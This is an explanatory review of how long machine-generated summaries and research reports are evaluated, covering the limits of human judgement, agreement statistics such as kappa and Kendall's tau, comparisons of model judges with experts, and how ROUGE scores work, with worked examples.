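# Evaluating long machine-generated text: the limits of human judgement and of ROUGE and BERTScore

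## What it means to evaluate a long machine-written text

Evaluating a machine-written text means judging how good it is, usually to choose between the programs that write such texts or to decide whether to trust a particular one. Today these programs are language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce prose on request. People use them to condense novels, bills and medical papers, and to write research reports of many pages. Researchers generally treat human judgement as the standard. The text being judged is the candidate, and the person who judges it is the evaluator. A summary or report also has a source, the document or documents it is based on. Some methods compare the candidate with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same task.

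### Long sources and long candidates

The evaluator's work depends on whether the source or the candidate text is long. A one-page summary of a novel takes two minutes to read, but checking it properly requires knowing the novel. A forty-page research report is slow to read, and its evaluator has to notice whether page 30 contradicts page 3 and decide how much one bad section should count against the rest. Research reports often have long sources too, since they cite dozens of papers that the evaluator may never have opened.

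Researchers disagree about where "long" begins. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) counts a summary as long from 150 words. *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reserves the word for texts of more than 5,000 words, or 40 minutes of reading at an assumed 125 words a minute. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a review of human evaluation in language research, sets no minimum and includes any free-form text other than translations and code. A finding about "long-form" text may therefore concern texts as short as a paragraph or as long as a small book.

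The table gives some typical sizes. The summary rows show averages that Krishna and colleagues collected. The other rows show medians from *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), counted in tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process.

| Kind of text | Source | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of a news story (CNN/DailyMail) | about 800 words | 60 words |
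| Summary of a biomedical article (PubMed) | 3,092 words | 205 words |
| Summary of a science fiction story (SQuALITY) | 5,194 words | 227 words |
| Summary of a government report (GovReport) | 7,551 words | 547 words |
| Creative writing | none | about 2,200 tokens |
| Clinical systematic review | many papers | about 4,500 tokens |
| Research report | many papers and web pages | about 9,600 tokens |
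| Scientific survey | many papers | about 36,000 tokens |

In English, 9,600 tokens are roughly 7,000 words, so a typical research report is about as long as the government reports that other systems summarize. A whole novel is longer than any source in the table, often ten or more times as long.

### What evaluators look for

Faithfulness, one of the three qualities that matter most here, is whether the source supports the statements in a summary. Krishna and colleagues count a statement as an error if it contradicts the source, or if the source does not state, strongly imply or logically entail it. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2023), a survey of evaluation practice, gives the example of a summary that turns a "former London mayoral candidate" into a "former London mayor". A true statement can also be unfaithful, as it would be if the summary added the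 candidate's correct date of birth and the source did not contain it. Gehrmann and colleagues note that such additions are welcome in some uses.

Coverage is whether a text includes the important content and leaves out the trivial. Some researchers score these two separately. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of necessary points that a research report contains and the share of its paragraphs that address the question at all.

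A text is coherent if it reads as an ordered, understandable whole. In *SummEval*, a collection of news summaries with human scores (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), the instructions to evaluators contrast coherence with "a heap of related information". The evaluators scored fluency, the quality of individual sentences, separately.

Coherence is the only one of the three main qualities that an evaluator can judge without the source. An invented event in a smooth paragraph looks just like a real one, and nothing on the page shows that a subplot is missing. An evaluator can still catch some errors from contradictions, since when two statements conflict, at least one is usually wrong. A good reference can also help with coverage, to the extent that its writer chose the right content. But when the source is long, the other two qualities take the longest to check, and they are also the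 ones that most need checking.

In practice, a system can also do well on one quality and poorly on another. Expert evaluators in *SummEval* gave one system, which picks out important sentences and rewrites them, 4.67 out of 5 for faithfulness but 2.38 for coherence, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

Terminology in this literature is inconsistent. *SummEval* uses "consistency" for faithfulness and "relevance" for coverage, while other papers use other names. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study that found 204 named dimensions of quality across 165 papers and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. It found 15 different meanings for the word "fluency".

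### How evaluators record a judgement

In a whole-text rating, the evaluator reads the entire text and gives it one score, often from 1 to 5, or one score for each quality. Fabbri and colleagues showed evaluators a news article with five summaries of it and asked them to rate each summary on four qualities. Ratings are easy to collect and average, but evaluators interpret a 3 differently. It is also unclear how to rate a report with thirty sound pages and one serious error.

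In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two texts instead of scoring each on a scale. Ranking extends this to three or more. Hwang and colleagues had experts read three reports on the same question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. The researchers then broke each ranking down into three pairwise preferences. A preference doesn't show which quality decided the choice, or how good either text is, since the better of two poor reports still wins.

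Evaluators can instead divide a candidate into short statements, called claims, and mark each one as supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims that are supported, so a summary with 27 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.90. This method shows where the errors are. It suits faithfulness much better than coherence, which depends on how sentences fit together, and it cannot detect omissions, because a missing point leaves no claim to mark. To measure coverage, evaluators can start from the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues had writers prepare at least 13 to 15 questions about each source, and evaluators then marked whether a summary contained enough to answer each one.

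No single evaluation protocol dominates. Of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues examined by hand, 26% used yes-or-no judgements (of whole texts or of parts), 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% used agreement scales such as 1 to 5, 21% used other numeric scales and 3% used ranking. Some papers used more than one protocol.

### Agreement between evaluators

Inter-annotator agreement is how far different evaluators give the same judgement of the same text. The plainest measure is the percentage of items on which they match, but this can be high by chance when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for that. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

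κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Suppose two evaluators check the same 100 claims. Each marks 90 as faithful and 10 as unfaithful, and they agree on 84. If each had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "faithful" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both "unfaithful" with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.11.

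The figure in the example is low because nearly all the agreement is on faithful claims. The two evaluators agree on 82 faithful claims but only 2 unfaithful ones, although each flagged ten errors. Had each marked 50 claims faithful and 50 unfaithful, the same 84 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.68.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some treat it as a flaw in the statistic. For example, in *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, nearly all evaluators answered "Yes" when asked about the quality of long answers, and kappa was low despite very high raw agreement. The paper attributes the low kappa to the lopsided labels rather than to genuine disagreement. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Evaluators who almost always answer "Yes" would agree just as often if they had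 barely read the text, so the high raw agreement is weak evidence that they can recognize a bad answer. When errors are rare and the purpose is to find them, it helps to report raw agreement, kappa and the overlap on the rare label together.

Even raw agreement depends on the counting rules. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study agreed on 55.0% of pairwise preferences when a tie from one expert and a clear choice from the other counted as disagreement. The paper reports 82.9% under a more lenient rule, which it describes as half credit for such cases. But half credit could raise 55.0% to at most 77.5%, so either the description or the figure must be wrong. Mei and colleagues found that only 51% of papers with more than one evaluator reported agreement at all. The median number of evaluators per study was three.

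### Comparing a method with human judgement

Testing an evaluation method is called meta-evaluation. It usually means scoring the same texts with the method and with people, then calculating how closely the two lists of scores correspond. Pearson correlation measures how near the paired scores lie to a straight line, so the sizes of the differences matter and one extreme text can change the result substantially. Kendall's τ (tau) uses only the order of the scores. It is the number of pairs of texts that the two lists rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four texts make six pairs, so if the lists agree on five and disagree on one, τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Both measures run from −1 to 1. Without ties, a τ of 0.40 means that the lists agree on 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

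Besides correlation, *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes testing whether an evaluation method can predict the label "faithful" or "unfaithful", or score a faithful summary above an unfaithful one.

A correlation also depends on what goes into it. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out two calculations. At the system level, researchers first average each system's scores over all documents and then correlate the averages. At the level of individual summaries, they correlate the scores of the different systems' summaries of one document, repeat this for every document, and average the correlations. This second calculation is a form of instance-level comparison, which concerns individual texts. An invented example shows how far the two can diverge:

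| System | Document 1: people | Document 1: metric | Document 2: people | Document 2: metric | Average: people | Average: metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The averages match exactly because errors on individual texts cancel out, so the system-level τ is 1. But on each document the metric and the people disagree about whether A or B is better, and the instance-level τ is only 0.33. These errors may not matter to a company choosing between two systems, but they should matter to someone reading a single report.

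Real results show the same gap. Hwang and colleagues compared a benchmark's automatic scores with experts' preferences among research reports and found a τ of 0.40 at the system level and 0.25 at the instance level. The system-level figure is rough because six systems make only 15 pairs. Reversing one pair moves τ by 0.13, and leaving out one system raised it from 0.40 to 0.70.

The names of the levels vary too. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) calls the document-by-document calculation "sample-level" and uses "summary-level" for a single correlation across all texts. Differences between easy and hard documents also affect this second correlation.

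### Why researchers want a cheap substitute

Careful human evaluation of long texts is expensive enough that most researchers skip it. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% had no human evaluation of those summaries. Mei and colleagues counted papers on long-form text in general at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and found that 192 of 289 (66%) included human evaluation in 2023, compared with 351 of 806 (44%) in 2025.

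Human evaluation of long texts is slow and expensive. Hwang and colleagues' experts took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three reports and were paid an average of $31 an hour. At that rate, collecting only overall preferences from two experts for each of 200 comparisons would take more than 300 hours and cost nearly $10,000. Detailed checking costs more. Gehrmann and colleagues cite an accuracy-checking exercise in which a 300-word text took 20 to 30 minutes and cost about $30. At that rate, a 7,000-word report would take a working day or more and cost around $700. Detecting small differences between systems also requires many judgements. For machine translation, the same survey cites an estimate that it takes 10,000 perfect judgements to establish a one-point difference on a 100-point scale.

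Human evaluation is too slow and expensive for developers who want to test every change to a system. Overlap metrics produce a score almost at once. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a candidate text shares with a reference, and BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning. Once somebody has written the references, both can score thousands of texts for very little money.

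## Why people judge long texts unreliably

Researchers test automatic methods against human judgements, so weaknesses in those judgements also weaken the tests. To judge a long text, an evaluator has to read it, remember it, check it against a source, weigh its strengths against its faults, and usually give a single score or choice. Something can go wrong at each step. Researchers have measured reading and agreement between evaluators in some detail, but have hardly measured memory.

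### Reading

Evaluators often don't read the whole text. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded this directly in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They paid 300 people recruited online $3 each to complete a tutorial and then compare ten pairs of chatbot responses. The study used 1,000 pairs, each with its prompt, and three people judged every pair. The text was blurred until people moved the mouse over it, so the program could log which words they uncovered, in what order and for how long. A word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

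People read 55% of the words in the responses by that measure. Nobody would reach 100%, since readers pass over words like "a" and "the" too quickly to register. People skipped few words near the start of a response and more towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. The researchers suggest that people often recognize the worse response early and stop reading it. That is plausible, but someone who stops early may miss a passage that would have changed their choice. Some participants in a pilot study complained that the mouse slowed them down, so the method may have encouraged skipping.

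People who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as people who disagreed, averaging 58% and 57% of the words. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of the judgements. But agreement is a weak test of quality here, because people who all skip the ending can easily agree about a response whose only serious error is in the ending. Agreement was low in any case. Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of evaluators, was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

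The researchers had left out the longest tenth of the items, and a prompt and its two responses averaged only 356 words in total. A typical research report is about twenty times that length. The study can't show how skipping changes with length, but people who skip the end of a 140-word response seem unlikely to read page 30 of a report carefully.

Experience with the task doesn't prevent skimming. In *Summarization from Leaderboards to Practice* (Demeter, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), three of the authors, all experienced summarization researchers, rated summaries of 60 documents that included scientific papers, bills and government reports. They also scored the readability of the human-written summaries from 1 to 5. Their average scores were all between 4.8 and 5 for news, but were 2.8, 4.5 and 4.0 for government reports.

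In a discussion afterwards, the stricter evaluator explained that they had read each text as if they would have to retell it in their own words. The other two had mostly skimmed. So part of the apparent disagreement about readability came from how they had read. The government summaries ran to about 500 words in one unbroken block, which is easy to skim but hard to understand. The team dropped its plan to evaluate a larger sample because they no longer thought it meaningful.

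### Remembering

Direct measurements of what evaluators remember from a long text are hard to find. The closest are mouse-tracking data, which show when people went back to something they had already read. People did this in 54% of trials, returning to the response they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected response in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Re-reading was more common among people who agreed with each other. But people who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often, probably because difficult choices cause both the switching and the disagreement.

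In that experiment, everything fitted on one screen and looking back took a second. An evaluator of a forty-page report who half remembers a figure from page 3 has to search for it or trust their memory. To notice that page 30 contradicts page 3, they have to still remember what page 3 said. Errors that depend on two distant passages should therefore be among the easiest to miss, though this is an inference that the experiment did not test. The data also suggest that looking back may not help much, since people mostly looked back at the response they already favoured.

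### Checking

In some evaluations, people don't check summaries against the source. Demeter and colleagues scored summaries for "apparent hallucinations" (invented content) by comparing them only with a human-written summary. Every system averaged between 4.75 and 4.89 on a scale where 5 meant no discernible hallucinations. Systems could get these scores either by inventing very little or by inventing things that sounded plausible.

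When evaluators check sources, they usually check a sample, and the choice of sample affects the result. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to pick five to eight claims central to a research report and judge whether the cited sources supported them. The researchers were testing a benchmark whose model judge, a language model that scores texts, worked from its own list of claims. When the researchers turned both sets of citation scores into preferences between reports, the experts and the model judge agreed on only 50% to 63% of pairs.

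The researchers then ran a second study in which 15 scientists checked 80 claims that the model judge had also checked. The scientists and the model agreed on whether the claim was fully supported for 69% of claims, and on whether the citation backed its claim for 75% of citations. The two studies measure agreement differently, so checking the same claims does not account for all of the increase. In 85% of the remaining disagreements about claims, the model accepted a claim that the scientist considered not fully supported. People checking carefully can evidently be stricter than a model, at least when someone has already picked out the claim and the relevant excerpts. Someone evaluating a whole report, or a novel that takes days to read, has to find these without help.

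### Weighing

Even an evaluator who has read and checked everything has to decide how much each quality matters. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on this decision. The sources came from five datasets: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles about the same event, recorded academic talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages. For each of 1,820 sources, evaluators saw the dataset's human-written summary and one summary from each of five leading language models of early 2026, in random order. Three crowd evaluators, recruited through an online platform, rated each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness (roughly coverage), faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and also ranked all six from worst to best.

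The human summaries scored higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. GPT-5.4's and Claude Opus 4.6's summaries scored higher than the human ones on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points.

An invented example shows what happens when an evaluator has to combine such ratings into one verdict:

| | Coverage | Faithfulness | Coherence | Equal weights | Coherence counts double | Faithfulness counts double |
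|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human summary | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| Model summary | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 17.0 | 16.5 |

The same ratings produce a tie, a win for the model or a win for the human writer, depending on the weights. Someone who sees only the verdict can't tell which weights the evaluator used, and evaluators may not know themselves.

Liu and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies, which asked people only for an overall preference, often favoured models. Smooth prose is easier to notice than a missing fact. Their ratings fit this explanation, but their rankings fit it less well. Evaluators ranked human summaries above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, so they did not favour the smoother prose overall. Perhaps they gave more weight to content because they also had to rate it separately. Differences in the datasets and in the quality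 of the human summaries could also explain the contrast with earlier work. The rankings alone would not have shown the models' advantage in coherence.

Another problem is that the study selected its crowd evaluators for agreement. Each candidate rated the summaries of 20 sources, which an expert had already rated, and passed only if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on every quality. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. The researchers later excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from those of the other evaluators. Krippendorff's alpha among the remaining scores was between 0.70 and 0.84, far higher than in the mouse-tracking study, but selecting evaluators this way will produce high agreement whether or not their judgements are right.

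The highest alpha, 0.84, was for the informativeness of summaries of novels, which are the hardest sources to read. According to the instructions for the models, the novels may exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. At an assumed 300 characters a minute, reading 100,000 characters would take about five and a half hours. If the 20 texts in the screening test were that long, qualifying would have taken more than 100 hours.

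The same problem appears in a smaller experiment, in which the researchers asked crowd workers to write new summaries because the models might have seen the originals in training. The writers had 120 minutes for each source. Finishing a text of 100,000 characters in that time would have meant reading more than 800 characters a minute, with no time left for writing.

Many evaluators, then, probably skimmed the novels or compared the six summaries mainly with one another. People who do this can agree closely, for example by giving the most detailed summary the highest score for informativeness. The study's quality checks, which used correlations between evaluators and repeated items, would not reveal these shortcuts.

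However, the main result does not depend on the novels. In a subset of 24 sources from each dataset, the original human summaries scored 0.34 to 0.45 points higher than the average model on informativeness in all five datasets, including news and scientific papers, which people could plausibly have read. In the model judges' scores, the human lead on scientific papers also grew with the length of the paper, from 0.18 points for the shortest third to 0.54 for the longest. If those scores are right, differences in coverage are largest where people have the most trouble checking them.

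### Agreement among experts

Hwang and colleagues tested how qualified people judge long reports under better conditions. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, to compare research reports on computer science questions. For each of 200 questions, two experts ranked the same three reports, drawn from a pool of six systems. The rankings gave 600 pairwise comparisons.

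The two experts each spent most of an hour on the same three reports, yet they agreed on only 55.0% of pairs. Random choices would have matched roughly a third to a half of the time, depending on how common ties were.

The researchers then compared these preferences with scores from ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark they were testing, which uses a model to judge citations, coverage and relevance. The benchmark's average score matched the experts' preferences on 51.6% of pairs, close to the 55.0% agreement between the experts. Hwang and colleagues take this to mean that the model agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is a low standard, because a method can meet it and still pick the wrong report in many cases.

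Disagreement between people explains only part of the mismatch. On pairs where both experts agreed, the benchmark matched them 62.4% of the time, and its correlation with the experts rose from 0.25 to 0.36 at the instance level and from 0.40 to 0.60 at the system level. One system, Elicit, caused much of the remaining difference. The benchmark ranked it second of six and the experts ranked it fifth, possibly because the researchers had reformatted its reports to match the others. Without Elicit, the system-level correlation on the agreed pairs was 1.00, although this is based on only five systems.

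One problem is that an overall preference is weak evidence of any particular quality, so a score that measures one quality can look useless when tested against overall preferences. In a smaller study, which took 90 minutes per comparison, experts also rated each quality separately. The benchmark's score for covering the necessary points matched their overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.00, but matched their ratings of coverage on 58.3%, with a correlation of 0.49.

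The benchmark's average score matched experts' overall preferences less often when the experts knew the topic more closely. In one group of comparisons, four experts chose questions near their own fields, and the score matched 65.0% of their preferences. In another, five experts wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and the score matched 57.3%. Agreement with the experts' separate ratings of citation support was also lower in the second group, at 53.3% compared with 63.3%. The researchers suggest that people who know the literature expect more from a citation. Agreement on relevance was higher in the second group, at 54.7% compared with 43.3%.

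Hwang and colleagues conclude that model judges can stand in for a general researcher better than for a specialist. The evidence for this is thin, though it may be true. The groups contained only 60 and 75 pairs, so a difference of about 8 percentage points could easily be chance. The questions also differed between the groups. Another system replaced Elicit in the second group, but that should have raised agreement, if anything, so it doesn't explain the fall in agreement. Only one expert judged each question in these groups, so the results don't show whether specialists agree with one another more or less than near-experts do.

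### Comparing agreement figures

An agreement of 55% looks poor compared with the figures for similar benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues collected results from five other benchmarks that also test research reports against people's pairwise preferences: OpenScholar, DeepResearchGym, DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch-ReportEval and ResearchQA.

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between evaluators | Agreement between evaluators and automatic scores |
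|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.72 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepResearch-ReportEval | 4 | not reported | 61.1% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% | 75% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the evaluators of ResearchQA were much better than those of ScholarQA-CS2. One benchmark reports kappa and the others report percentages, and their rules for ties differ. The choice of systems matters as well, because people agree more easily when one report is clearly better. Hwang and colleagues demonstrated this with their own data by recalculating both figures for different subsets of the six systems:

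| Systems included | Agreement between experts | Agreement between experts and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three of clearly different quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The two most different in quality | 73.1% | 83.7% |

With the same experts and the same benchmark, agreement between experts varied by 18 percentage points and agreement with the benchmark by 40, depending on which systems were compared. A researcher could therefore raise the agreement figures by including a weak system. Developers usually need to compare two good systems, or two versions of the same one, so the relevant figures for them are those for the best systems, where the experts agreed with the benchmark less than half the time.

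### Errors and differences of taste

Two evaluators may disagree because one has made a mistake or because they want different things from a text. An evaluator who misread a source, missed a contradiction or never reached the last ten pages would normally change their judgement once somebody pointed this out. A difference of taste remains even after both have read everything and agree on the facts. One may prefer the report that covers more ground and the other the report with better citations.

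Mistakes and differences of taste call for different remedies. Averaging over more evaluators reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a mistake that most people share, such as skipping the ending. When tastes differ, averaging gives the majority's preference, which may suit other readers badly. Reporting the separate ratings, or choosing evaluators who resemble the intended readers, is more useful in that case.

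It is hard to tell which kind of disagreement has occurred. To find out, Hwang and colleagues showed experts 151 cases where the experts and the model judge had disagreed about whether a passage was relevant, along with the model's reasoning where available. Experts could keep their own answer, switch to the model's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. They switched more often on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on questions they had written themselves. Experts may switch because they realize they were wrong, but people who know less about a topic may also defer to any confident explanation.

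The experts' rankings suggest that taste also plays a part. The researchers compared each expert's overall preferences with that expert's ratings of the separate qualities. Although both used the same criteria, one expert's preferences most closely matched their ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's most closely matched their ratings for relevance and support from citations.

Judgements of fiction depend even more on taste. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven undergraduates in English and psychology compared 60 pairs of machine-written stories of 400 to 600 words. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. Their agreement across these judgements averaged 53.8%, compared with 50% for coin flips, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.070. An earlier study using the same criteria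 found an alpha of about 0.72, but its stories differed more in quality.

Readers' written comments show that they looked for different things. On one pair, a reader preferred the story that was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life", while another preferred its rival because it "delves deeper" into a character. The study's statistical analysis also suggests that readers weighted the qualities differently, with two relying more on engagement and authenticity than the others did. Readers could still agree when a difference was clear enough to all of them, and on another pair all seven chose the same story.

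Different weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because readers also disagreed about the qualities themselves. They agreed on which story was more engaging just 53.3% of the time, and on narrative complexity 52.1%. Readers may mean different things by these words, or some of their answers may have been close to random. The rules didn't allow ties, so a reader who saw no difference had to pick a story anyway. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* acknowledges that noise may contribute to the low agreement. Each reader judged each pair only once, but repeating some pairs later would have helped distinguish stable tastes from random answers, because random answers should change more often.

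In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a brief study of text written in a particular person's style. Evaluators' agreement ratios were 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on usefulness. This order is consistent with taste mattering more for style and usefulness than for content. But the ratios don't correct for chance, so the exact differences mean little.

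Unclear instructions can also make careful evaluators disagree. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods to measure the share of statements with supporting evidence. When only the source paper counted as evidence, human-written news summaries of scientific papers scored 0.689, while model-written ones averaged 0.741. When web pages counted as well, the human summaries no longer scored lower. The human writers had added background that was true but absent from the paper. Two evaluators who both notice such an addition may mark it differently if nobody has told them whether background is allowed.

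### Repeating an evaluation

If an evaluation measures a real difference between systems, a second group of people should be able to find it again. Junker (2025) tested this in *ReproHum #0729-04* with a published evaluation of MemSum, a program that summarizes long documents by selecting sentences from them. The original study compared MemSum with an older program, NeuSum, on 63 biomedical papers. Evaluators saw two seven-sentence summaries next to the human-written abstract and chose the better one without reading the paper.

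Junker used the same papers and summaries and a version of the same software, with four new evaluators. The result reversed:

| | Average rank of MemSum | Average rank of NeuSum |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 1.38 | 1.57 |
| Repetition | 1.49 | 1.46 |

A lower rank is better, and a rank of 1.5 for both would be an exact tie. Agreement among the four evaluators was also low, with a kappa of 0.17.

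This is weaker evidence against human evaluation than it seems, because neither study found a statistically significant difference in overall quality. In the original study, evaluators preferred MemSum in 60% of about 60 comparisons, which would not be unusual even if the two programs were equally good. The original study therefore had not established a difference for the repetition to confirm.

The task was also very hard. In more than half of the pairs, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. The evaluators, students of computational linguistics and related fields, said afterwards that the medical language and the similarity of the summaries had made the choice difficult. The original evaluators could skip unclear cases, while the new ones had to choose. They had also rated coverage and repetition separately, which may have influenced their view of overall quality.

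Average scores can be stable when the same people rate the same texts again. In a study by Demeter and colleagues, the same three people rated one system's summaries in two rounds, each comparing it with different competitors. The system's average scores barely changed, from 3.97 to 4.06 for readability and from 3.72 to 3.76 for useful content. But two of the three raters had mostly skimmed. If they skimmed in both rounds, they could have missed the same things twice and still produced stable scores.

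## ROUGE: counting shared words

Two people may score the same long text differently, but ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) always gives the same result for the same texts and settings. Lin introduced it in *ROUGE* (2004) for the Document Understanding Conferences, which evaluated programs that summarized news. According to Lin, even a simple human evaluation on that scale would take more than 3,000 hours.

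The summaries in those evaluations were about 10 to 400 words long, and most tasks asked for 100 words or fewer. Lin compared each summary with one to four references. Researchers have since applied ROUGE to much longer texts. *STRUCTSURVEY* (2026), for example, uses it to score machine-written scientific surveys. *References Matter* (2025) found ROUGE in 79% of the recent conference papers on summarization it examined.

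### How the scores work

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. If a word appears three times in the candidate and twice in the reference, it counts as two matches. With M as the total number of matches, the formulas are:

precision = M / (number of n-grams in the candidate)

recall = M / (number of n-grams in the reference)

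F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the candidate that matches the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that the candidate matches. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. Precision is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall is the LCS length divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines them as before. All these scores run from 0 to 1, though many papers multiply them by 100.

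Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the budget after a long debate", and two candidates report the same event:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| False: "the committee approved the budget after a long debate" | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| True: "after lengthy discussion members voted the spending plan down" | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 |

All three sentences have nine words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The false candidate shares eight of its nine words with the reference. The word "approved" changes two of its eight pairs of adjacent words, so six match. The true candidate shares only "after" and "the" with the reference. These appear in the opposite order there, so the LCS is one word long.

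Many ROUGE programs can also apply stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "rejects" matches "rejected". Stemming would not help here, because the true candidate uses different words altogether. BERTScore is meant to solve this problem by matching words with similar meanings.

Lin included ROUGE-L because counting word pairs can miss differences in word order. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", then "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" get the same ROUGE-2 score, since each shares only the pair "the gunman" with the reference. Their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50. Stemming, which lets "kill" match "killed", widens the gap to 1.00 and 0.50 on ROUGE-L and also separates the two sentences on ROUGE-2, where they get 1.00 and 0.33.

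Lin's package also has less common variants. ROUGE-W gives extra credit when matching words are next to each other. ROUGE-S counts pairs of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words between them. It gives the two police sentences 0.50 and 0.17. ROUGE-SU also counts single words, so a sentence with the right words in reverse order still gets some credit.

### The effect of a candidate's length

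A longer candidate usually gains recall and loses precision. The committee example shows this for ROUGE-1:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the committee rejected the budget" | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| The whole reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The whole reference plus nine words that don't match | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The original evaluations used only recall. Adding words to a candidate can never reduce its recall, so a program could have raised its score by writing more if the evaluations had not limited the length of summaries. Without such a limit, F1 is the safer choice, and many later papers report it.

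F1 also has a problem, because it penalizes candidates whose length differs from the reference's. A candidate twice as long as the reference can't score above 0.67 on ROUGE-1, even if it contains every word of the reference, and one three times as long can't score above 0.50. The same limits apply to candidates a half or a third of the reference's length. This hardly matters for a news summary with a fixed limit of 100 words. But for a research report, where 5,000 and 10,000 words may both be reasonable, F1 partly measures how close the candidate's length is to the one the reference's writer happened to choose.

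Writing more can raise F1 when the extra words raise recall more than they lower precision. *STRUCTSURVEY* compared its system with an older one, SurveyForge, which wrote shorter surveys. The newer system had higher recall (0.448 versus 0.419 for ROUGE-1, and 0.125 versus 0.115 for ROUGE-2) and about the same precision. Surveys that grew more in length also tended to gain more in F1, with a correlation of 0.674 for ROUGE-1 and 0.394 for ROUGE-2.

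The paper concludes that its system covers more relevant concepts without adding off-topic material. This may be true, but the ROUGE scores are weak evidence for it, because extra paragraphs about the same subject will repeat many of the same technical terms and ordinary words whether or not they add anything useful. Comparing surveys cut to equal length would have been a better test.

### One reference for many good texts

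People choose different content for a summary and word it differently. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) asked people to summarize 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had used. Articles averaged 17 sentences, including 5.4 that at least one of the five people working on the article highlighted, but only 0.6 that three or more did. When the summary had to answer three given questions, the average highlighted by three or more people rose to 1.4. A single reference summary is therefore fairer when the task says what the summary is for.

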